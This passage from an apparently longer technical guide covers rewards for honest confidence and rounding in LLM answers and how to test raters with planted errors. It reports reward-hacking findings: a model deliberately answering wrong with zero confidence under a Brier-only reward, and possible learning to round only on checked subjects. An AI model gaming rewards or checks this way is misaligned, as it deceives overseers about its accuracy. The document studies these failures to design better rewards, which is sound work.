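The fine version beats the coarse one when 2f is greater than 1.6c, that is, when f is greater than 0.8c. The coarse version beats silence when c is above 0.625 (1 / 1.6), and the fine version beats silence when f is above 0.5.

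Suppose the town council asks how many passengers its buses carry on a weekday. The model's best guess is 4,732, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 400. A reader would take "about 4,700" as rounded to the nearest hundred and "about 5,000" as rounded to the nearest thousand.

| What the model writes | True if the number is | Probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
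| "4,732" | exactly 4,732 | 0.001 | −1.00 |
| "about 4,700" | 4,650 to 4,750 | 0.10 | −0.84 |
| "about 5,000" | 4,500 to 5,500 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 |

Only "about 5,000" scores higher than giving no number. A range can score higher than a round number because the model can centre it on its best guess. "Between 4,200 and 5,200" is just as wide as "about 5,000" but has a 0.79 probability of being correct and an average score of 0.26.

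Huang and colleagues tested their system on GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 questions. They used separate questions to set the thresholds, choosing the highest-scoring pair that kept unsupported claims safely below 10 percent. In the table, "detail kept" counts a coarse claim as 0.6 of a fine one.

| Treatment of the answers | Claims left (of 11,705) | Supported | Detail kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
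| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Accept or reject whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| Keep, coarsen or omit | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |

The system raised the supported share from 92.3 to 98.7 percent and kept 93.8 percent of the detail. But coarsening contributed little to this result. Each coarsened claim loses 0.4 of its detail, so the totals imply that the system coarsened only about 260 claims and omitted 620. Deleting claims without coarsening any would have achieved more than four fifths of the gain in score.

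The system also edits finished answers without training the model that writes them, so GPT-5.4's next draft will contain the same kinds of unsupported detail. Because the experiment covered claims of every kind, it doesn't show how well the system replaces precise figures with rougher ones.

### How much credit a rounded figure deserves

Using the 0.6 as a training reward would encourage vague figures. If "about 4,700" and "about 5,000" earn the same credit, the coarser figure is always at least as good, and "more than ten" would be better still. This does little harm in Huang and colleagues' system, which offers only one coarse version of each claim, but a model that writes its own figures could make them coarser without limit.

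The credit therefore has to fall as figures get coarser, as it does in GRANOLA. If a supported figure scores w and an unsupported one scores −1, a figure with probability p of being right scores (1 + w)p − 1 on average. Including it is better than omitting it, which scores 0, when p is above 1 / (1 + w), so a figure that earns less credit has to be more likely to be right.

The next table applies this to the passenger estimate, with an assumed credit of 1 for the exact number, 0.8 for the nearest hundred and 0.6 for the nearest thousand.

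| Standard deviation of the model's estimate | "4,732" | "about 4,700" | "about 5,000" | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.60 | "4,732" |
| 10 | −0.92 | 0.74 | 0.60 | "about 4,700" |
| 50 | −0.98 | 0.06 | 0.60 | "about 5,000" |
| 400 | −1.00 | −0.82 | 0.11 | "about 5,000" |
| 1,000 | −1.00 | −0.93 | −0.41 | Nothing |

With these credits, the model does best by giving more digits only when it knows more.

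The credits needn't be arbitrary. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) measure how much a claim narrows down the possibilities:

information = 1 − log(possibilities left) / log(possibilities at the start)

The public database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28.

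The same formula works for figures. If the passenger count could be any whole number up to 100,000, "about 4,700" leaves 100 possibilities and earns a credit of 0.6, while "about 5,000" leaves 1,000 and earns 0.4. At a credit of 0.4, a figure needs a probability above 0.71 for stating it to have a higher expected score than omitting it, and "about 5,000" has a probability of only 0.69. A developer should try several sets of credits on real answers before using one in training, because a small change can make the model omit a useful estimate.

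Goren and colleagues use the formula to evaluate a method they call Selective Abstraction. It resembles Huang and colleagues' system, but the model writes progressively coarser versions of each doubtful claim, rates its confidence in each version, and uses the most specific one whose rating clears a threshold. For biographies written by GPT-5.2, the average error rate across different amounts of retained detail was 35.61 percent lower with this method than with deleting the doubtful claims. Over five models, the average reduction was 20.68 percent on biographies and 13.24 percent on questions about other subjects.

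Coarsening helped more here than in Huang and colleagues' test, perhaps because this method offers several levels of detail between the original claim and leaving it out. In a separate comparison, people and LLM judges generally preferred the coarsened answers to ordinary ones. That is encouraging, since Goren and colleagues note that raters in several earlier studies were told to favour specific answers.

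### A score for honest ranges

A model can also state its uncertainty directly by giving a range and a confidence level. Rewarding it whenever the range contains the true value would not work, because "between zero and a billion" would nearly always win. The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler described in 1972, also charges for width:

score = (u − l) + (2 / α) × (distance from the true value to the range)

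Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range, and α is the chance of a miss that the stated confidence allows, which is 0.1 for a 90 percent range. The distance is zero if the true value lies inside the range. Lower scores are better, so a developer would use the negative of the score as the reward.

The model gets its best expected score by reporting its honest range. Suppose it raises the upper end by one unit. This always adds one unit of width, and it reduces the penalty by 2 / α units if the true value lies above the range. The average reduction is therefore 2 / α times the probability that the true value lies above the range, which equals the added width when that probability is α / 2. With a 90 percent range, the model should stop raising the upper end when it believes there is a 5 percent chance that the true value is higher. The same argument puts 5 percent below the lower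 end, which leaves 90 percent inside.

For the passenger estimate, with its standard deviation of 400, the scores are as follows.

| Range given as a 90 percent range | Chance that it contains the true number | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,732 to 4,732 | 0.001 | 6,380 |
| 4,632 to 4,832 | 0.20 | 4,780 |
| 4,074 to 5,390 | 0.90 | 1,650 |
| 3,532 to 5,932 | 0.997 | 2,410 |
| 2,732 to 6,732 | over 0.999 | 4,000 |

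The honest range, 4,074 to 5,390, has the best score. The model loses by claiming too much precision and by claiming too little.

In this form, a question about billions of dollars would count for far more than one about thousands of passengers. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, therefore take logarithms of the range's ends and the true value before calculating the score. A range from 4,000 to 5,000 is then penalized as much as one from 4 million to 5 million. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) proves that honest ranges still get the best score in this version. The logarithmic version can't handle zero or negative values, so a question about a change in profits would need the ordinary version.

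Qin and Andriushchenko used the score to evaluate models, not to train them. They asked 11 models for 90 percent ranges on 1,000 forecasting questions, such as the shortfall in the world's silver supply in 2025, and let the models search older news. No model's ranges contained the true value 90 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1 percent, and DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5 percent. For most models, the ranges contained the true value more than 80 percent of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65 percent of the time when it was above 100,000. Forecasting is harder than recalling established facts, but a model that gives ranges that are too narrow for forecasts may well do the same for facts.

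### Training models to state honest confidence

Several experiments since 2025 have trained models with rewards that favour honesty in the same way, mostly for confidence in a single answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model answers a question and states its confidence, q, between 0 and 1. The reward combines correctness with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the confidence and the outcome:

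right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −q²

If the model has a 70 percent chance of being right, it earns an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70 percent confidence and 0.40 if it claims certainty. The paper proves that honest confidence always maximises the reward and that, among answers given with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right earns the most.

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic formula to reward the confidence a model expresses in an answer it has already written. If the same reward can also change the answer, the model can cheat, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Suppose the developer uses the Brier score without the point for correctness. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right then scores −p(1 − p) on average. The best possible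 score is 0, which the model can reach with an answer that is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A wrong answer is much easier to guarantee, so the model can answer "Unknown" with zero confidence.

Giving the Brier score too much weight has a milder version of the same effect. If the developer keeps the point for correctness but doubles the Brier score, an honest answer earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. On a question the model would get right 30 percent of the time, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

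Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with each of these rewards. The table shows its accuracy on questions about supplied texts. The researchers had removed some of the texts to make the questions harder.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
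| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier score, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on hard questions and about a sixth on easy ones, as the calculation predicts. On one set of mathematics problems the same reward did almost no harm, and on another it reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The theory shows when cheating would increase the reward, but a model may or may not learn to cheat during training.

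In theory, a reward that penalises overconfidence especially heavily gives the model no reason to answer wrongly, but with one such reward, accuracy on the easier problems in one mathematics set fell from 53 to 33 percent. The plain combination of correctness and Brier score is a safer starting point. It left the model well calibrated on the other mathematics set, meaning its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right. Training on correctness alone left the model overconfident.

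*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the error rate a developer is willing to accept. It pools answers to many questions, sorts them by confidence, and finds the confidence threshold that lets the model answer the most questions without exceeding that rate. Right answers above the threshold earn a reward, and so do wrong answers below it. On its own, this scheme rewards a wrong answer more than a right one when confidence is low, so it would need a separate reward for correctness.

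*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends calibration rewards to models that consider a distribution of possible answers. This is closer to what we need for figures, because a model can be unsure whether a number is 4,600 or 4,800 without doubting that it is in the thousands.

*BAGEN* (2026) trained models to give ranges for an agent's remaining token budget. The models first imitated example ranges, and the width of those ranges largely determined what they learned.

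| Width of the example ranges | Ranges containing the true value | Average error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of the remaining budget | 26% | 45% |
| 100 tokens | 47% | 49% |
| 1,000 tokens | over 90% | 170% |

The widest ranges nearly always contained the true value, but a midpoint that was off by 170 percent was of little use to a planner. Adding reinforcement learning did not improve on the middle row, and the share of ranges containing the true value levelled off near 47 percent. An honest scoring rule sets the model's target, but the model also has to learn how uncertain it is.

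### Training a model to round

None of these experiments rewards a model for choosing the grain size of a figure in its own answer. Yona and colleagues suggest using their method of combining answers as a reward model for this purpose, but only as future work. The nearest experiment trains a separate model to rewrite claims. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, made the training examples in four steps:

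1. A small Llama model answered each question 100 times.
2. GPT-4o grouped the answers by meaning.
3. Starting from the most common answer, it added similar ones until the group covered a chosen share of the 100. For the date of Brexit, a group that started with 2020 would take in 2019 before 2016.
4. It wrote a less specific claim that fitted every answer in the group.

The researchers then used questions with known answers to find how large the group had to be for a given accuracy, which gave them a statistical guarantee for similar questions. They also trained a Llama model to rewrite a claim for a requested level of confidence. Some versions also learned from pairs of rewrites, in which the researchers preferred the one that suited the requested level.

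The trained rewriters followed the requested level more closely than an untrained model, even on biographies, although their training examples came only from short questions. One rewriter left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level, but at a moderate level it changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "in the year 1994", which is the kind of rounding a developer would want.

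At a higher level, the same rewriter said that Díaz was born on a day that "is not a typical or common birthdate", which is safe only because it conveys almost no information. Counting digits would not catch such a rewrite because it contains no digits.

### How rounding rewards go wrong

The calculations so far assume that the rater labels every figure correctly. But a rater with four checks for 20 figures may catch only 14 percent of the wrong ones, as calculated earlier. If an unchecked figure earns the full credit for its grain size, an invented exact number averages 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. A rounded figure that is certainly right earns only 0.6, so the scoring does not favor rounding.

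In the passenger example, "about 5,000" gets a higher reward than "4,732" only if the rater catches at least 27 percent of wrong figures. Catching that many would take eight checks instead of four. A developer who can't run eight can still apply the discounting rule and withhold credit from exact figures until the answer supports them.

LLM judges can label every figure, but some penalise rounding. With Huang and colleagues' point system and the acceptance rates given earlier for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a true exact figure would average 0.66 points (0.83 − 0.17) and a true rounded one would average −0.02 (0.6 × 0.61 − 0.39). A developer should test a judge on correctly rounded figures before using it this way.

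A model can also get credit for caution while keeping every digit, by writing "about 4,732". If the judge allows a 5 percent margin for any figure preceded by "about", this answer passes for every true value from about 4,507 to 4,981, yet a reader who sees four digits may assume that somebody counted. The scoring rule should therefore ignore "about" and infer the precision from the digits, so that "about 4,732" must be correct to the last digit. The rule also has to specify how to read trailing zeros, since "5,000" could be rounded to the nearest hundred or thousand.

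A model can also make the opposite mistake and round everything. Giving less credit for coarser figures discourages this, but a very coarse figure that is certain to be right can still score higher than no answer. Huang and colleagues warn that vagueness alone could make a weak system look trustworthy, and they recommend reporting how much supported detail remains as well as how much of the answer is supported. For a single question, the rubric can set the coarsest grain size that earns credit. In the bus example, a payback time of "between 5 and 50 years" should earn nothing, because the council needs to know whether the payback time is shorter than a bus's 12-year life. "Between 13 and 16 years" would answer that question as well as an exact figure.

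The hardest problem is that these rewards need a true value, or at least a reliable verdict on the claim. The interval score can't be calculated without the true value. Developers can train on questions with known answers and hope that the habit carries over to figures nobody can check. Jiang and colleagues' biographies suggest that some of it does, but those claims could still be checked against Wikipedia. A model might also learn which subjects get checked and round only on those.

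This kind of reward cannot help the rater decide whether the 23.7 percent maintenance saving in the bus answer should have been "about 25 percent", because the neighbouring town never held a trial. Rounding would only make the invented figure look more modest. If published trials elsewhere had found savings of between 5 and 25 percent, the model could give that range and cite the trials, which the rater could check.

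## Testing a protocol with planted errors

A developer who adopts any of the rules described so far can find out whether raters catch more wrong figures as a result. The method is to plant errors, also called seeding them, in answers whose figures the developer has already confirmed:

1. Confirm every figure in a set of answers against its source.
2. Copy each answer and alter one or two figures in the copy.
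3. Mix altered and unaltered answers into the raters' normal work, without showing any rater both versions.
4. Record the miss rate, the false alarm rate and the minutes per answer.
5. Change the protocol and repeat the test with fresh answers.
6. Keep the test ratings out of the training data, or the reward model will learn from the errors that raters missed.

If there are enough raters, it is better to assign half of them at random to the new protocol than to test all of them before and after adopting it, because other things may change between the two tests.

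The alterations should cover every kind of fault that raters will meet. A corrected version of the bus answer could supply these:

| Kind of error | Confirmed text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | $750,000 per electric bus | $570,000 per electric bus |
| Wrong unit | 800,000 litres of diesel a year | 800,000 gallons of diesel a year |
| Wrong condition | Range of 310 km in mild weather | Range of 310 km in winter |
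| Added digits | Battery loss of 2 percent a year | Battery loss of 2.14 percent a year |
| Invented statistic | (nothing) | Drivers took 12.4 percent fewer sick days |

If a developer plants a false bus price but leaves the extra purchase cost at $10 million, a rater can catch the error with arithmetic. If the developer also changes the cost to $2.8 million to match, the rater can catch the error only by looking up the price. A test should include both kinds of error and report the results separately.

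A rater catches a planted error if they give the figure no credit, whether they mark it "contradicted" or "unconfirmed". A rater raises a false alarm if they give no credit to a correct figure that they could have confirmed.

Planted errors can easily be too obvious. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, had to replace a first set because AI models found nearly all the errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors at three levels of severity in recent scientific papers. They spread 12 errors over three copies of each paper, since a text full of mistakes would be unlike normal work. One subtle error changed a ratio in a summary from 0.34 to 0.35. A clear one changed the time that a method 200 times faster needed for a 13-hour calculation from 4 minutes to 6. A blatant one changed 14 galaxies to 140.

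### Better discrimination or greater strictness

Suppose raters catch 60 percent of wrong figures and reject 10 percent of right ones. After the developer tells them to distrust numbers, they catch 80 percent of wrong figures but also reject 25 percent of right ones, so the catch rate alone overstates the improvement.

The measure d′ ("d-prime") expresses how well raters tell wrong figures from right ones, as the gap between the two rejection rates after converting each to standard deviations on a normal curve:

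d′ = z(share of wrong figures rejected) − z(share of right figures rejected)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. Before the instruction, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.53. Afterwards it is 0.84 − (−0.67), or 1.51. The raters became stricter without getting any better at telling the figures apart. If they rejected both kinds of figure equally often, d′ would be 0.

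The next table applies these rates to an answer with 20 figures, two of them wrong, and adds a change that does improve discrimination.

| Protocol | d′ | Wrong figures caught (of 2) | Right figures rejected (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Instruction to distrust numbers | 1.5 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Better discrimination | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

With the instruction, raters catch 0.4 more errors per answer but also reject 2.7 more correct figures. That could be worthwhile for drug doses, but for most answers it would teach the model to leave out numbers that people need.

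The same distinction applies to the LLM judges misled by plausible explanations. Cai and colleagues found that the judges' average d′ barely changed, so the judges had mainly become more lenient. The researchers recommend reporting results for correct and incorrect answers separately.

A warning can help raters tell true answers from false ones. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 419 people, some of whom saw a notice that a chatbot's answers might be inaccurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the notice lowered the average accuracy rating of slightly false answers from 3.29 to 3.13 and of very false ones from 2.56 to 2.30, while the rating of true answers stayed at about 4.0. But a reader could doubt many of the false answers, such as the claim that the sun looks pale violet from space, without looking anything up. A warning may help less when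 a wrong figure looks as plausible as the right one.

Many tests leave out the false alarm rate. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in research papers and confirmed that a reader could detect each one. Telling two AI models to cross-check numbers and figures raised the share they caught from 12.1 to 22.2 percent. But Alharbi tried this instruction only on altered papers, so the models may simply have raised more objections overall.

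### How many errors to plant

If raters miss 40 of 100 planted errors, the true miss rate is plausibly between 31 and 50 percent. A second test with 32 misses would therefore be poor evidence that a new protocol works.

A developer needs about 350 planted errors under each protocol to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 40 to 30 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a fall from 40 to 20 percent takes only about 80 per protocol. These sample sizes are correct only if each error is caught or missed independently of the others, but one careless rater can miss a dozen. Spreading the errors over many raters reduces this problem, though a developer should still allow for a larger sample.

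Correct figures are easier to collect than altered ones, since every altered answer contains many of them. With 100 altered figures and 900 correct ones, a d′ of 1.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.3. The formula gives no finite value when either rate is 0 or 100 percent, so it works better for a group of raters than for one person with ten test figures.

The time per answer also matters, because if a protocol raises the average from 15 minutes to 20, the same budget covers a quarter fewer answers. Recording which figures raters looked up separates errors that nobody checked from errors that a rater checked and accepted. The second group shows how reliable the checks are, which an earlier calculation assumed to be 70 percent.

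### What attentive people catch

No protocol is likely to bring the miss rate close to zero. People miss many planted errors even when finding faults is their job.

| Who looked for errors | Kind of error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers for a medical journal | Major faults of method | 29–33% |
| Software inspectors working alone | Faults in code | 20–40% |
| Spreadsheet inspectors | Mixed | 60% on average |
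| Proofreaders | Complex spelling errors | 66% |
| Proofreaders | Simple spelling errors | 81% |

The first row comes from *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008). Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. In a smaller 1998 test, described in *The Peer Review Process*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a paper, and no reviewer found more than five.

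The other rows come from *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016). The 60 percent is an average over nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In one study of experienced spreadsheet developers, fewer than 60 percent of participants caught even the simplest errors, and fewer than 10 percent caught the three hardest. In another, experience made inspectors faster but no better at finding errors. For a rater checking figures, spreadsheets are probably a closer comparison than medical papers, where many of the faults concern trial design.

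Groups find more errors than individuals. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) cites a 1999 experiment by Panko in which individuals found 63 percent of the errors in a spreadsheet and groups of three found 83 percent. Three people who missed errors independently and pooled everything they found would catch 95 percent (1 − 0.37³). The groups' lower rate suggests that people tend to miss the same errors, although the groups may also have dropped some correct objections. The spreadsheet had about 20 different formulas and took around 45 minutes to inspect, three times as long as the rater of the bus answer has to check 20 figures.

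Training has a limited effect. The *BMJ* trial gave some reviewers a workshop and others a self-teaching package. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that the two trained groups then found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. The trained groups also recommended rejection more often, in 92 and 84 percent of cases compared with 76 percent. Every test paper contained errors, so the trial can't show whether training made reviewers more perceptive or only harsher. Six months later, the benefit was no longer apparent. A developer who trains raters should therefore repeat the planted-error test after a few months.

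### An experiment with 2,784 people

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to a rater's work, reported in *Bias in the Loop*. They recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a value, supposedly extracted by an AI, for a particular year and category of emissions. Participants had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the values themselves and planted errors of the kinds that language models make in this task.

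Each participant saw ten tables, each with a value. The first three values were either all right or all wrong, to test whether first impressions affected later judgements. They had no meaningful effect. The researchers scored participants' judgements on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Mistake in the digits | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
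| Value that broke the definition in the instructions | 31% |

Even with the evidence on the same screen, participants missed almost a fifth of the digit errors and more than a fifth of the misattributed values. They had the most trouble when they needed to understand what the figure should measure. In one table, recognizing that the suggested value was right took specialist knowledge, and only 21 percent of participants judged it correctly.

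Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer values, so they missed more wrong ones but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The extra work mainly made people more lenient, and a rating form that requires a written reason only for rejecting a figure would probably do the same. The form could instead require the supporting passage when a rater accepts a figure and the conflicting passage when they reject it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct them.

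**Incentives.** The researchers offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they finished in the most accurate tenth. The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was too small or too unlikely, or because people were already trying their best.

A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who viewed them less favourably caught more wrong values and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct ones. These attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

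The mix of tables gave suspicious people a slight advantage. Four of the seven tables had errors, so someone who rejected every table would have scored 57 percent, and someone who accepted every table would have scored 43 percent. In an answer with two wrong figures out of 20, rejecting every figure would score 10 percent. So the result doesn't show that a developer should hire only sceptics. A developer can give every rater the same planted errors and see who has the highest d′, without asking about attitudes.

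There was no group that checked the tables without an AI suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much the suggestions themselves affected people.

### Testing LLM judges and checking tools

LLM judges and checking tools need the same test, and their results vary widely. Zubeldia and colleagues planted numerical errors in astrophysics papers and had models review them. Given only a one-sentence request for a review, GPT-5.5 caught 80 percent of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 56 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 13 percent. Detailed instructions raised Claude's share to 79 percent and Gemini's to 58 percent. A version of Claude that could write and run code caught 91 percent, the highest share of any system.

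A tool with access to sources may not open them. The same version of Claude could download the papers an article cited but never did, and it caught 27 percent of the planted citation errors. A system that had to retrieve the cited papers caught 47 percent. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better, requiring retrieval gave no advantage.

Pooling several systems finds more errors. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of 100 planted errors and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the authors had reported every measure. But Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers and the worst made 125, so the best may have caught more errors partly because it was stricter.

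When studies do report false positives, they may give the share of objections that were wrong rather than the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct statements that were rejected. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker that caught 60 percent of 90 planted mistakes. In a separate set of papers, researchers confirmed 263 of the checker's 316 objections, so 17 percent were wrong. If a judge examines 100 correct figures and ten wrong ones, and rejects two of the correct and eight of the wrong, a fifth of its objections are mistaken but its false alarm rate is 2 percent. To calculate d′, the developer has to count the correct figures that the judge accepted.

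### Signs to watch in the trained model

A protocol can pass this test and still teach the model something unwanted. After each round of training, the developer should put the same few hundred questions to the old and new models and compare the two on four measures.

| Measure | What a rise may mean | What a fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Figures per answer | More useful detail, or padding | Fewer inventions, or vaguer answers |
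| Significant digits per figure | Better evidence, or false precision | Sensible rounding, or figures too coarse to use |
| Share of figures with a source | Raters are enforcing the sourcing rule | Raters have stopped enforcing it |
| Share of sources that hold up when opened | Better sourcing | More invented or misattributed sources |

Software can count the first three. Opening a random sample of the sources is enough for the fourth. Zubeldia and colleagues' citation checker gives one of five verdicts: supported, weakly supported, partially supported, contradicted or unrelated. A developer should count a figure as verified only if the verdict is "supported".

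The last two measures are best read together. Suppose the share of figures with a source rises from 40 to 90 percent, while the share of sources that hold up falls from 80 to 50 percent. Figures with a good source then rise from 32 to 45 percent of the total, but figures with a bad source rise from 8 to 45 percent. A developer who tracked only the share of figures with a source would think the rule was working well.

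The planted-error test also needs answers from the newly trained model. Wen and colleagues found that training made wrong answers harder for raters to spot, and a test that reused the old model's answers would miss that change.
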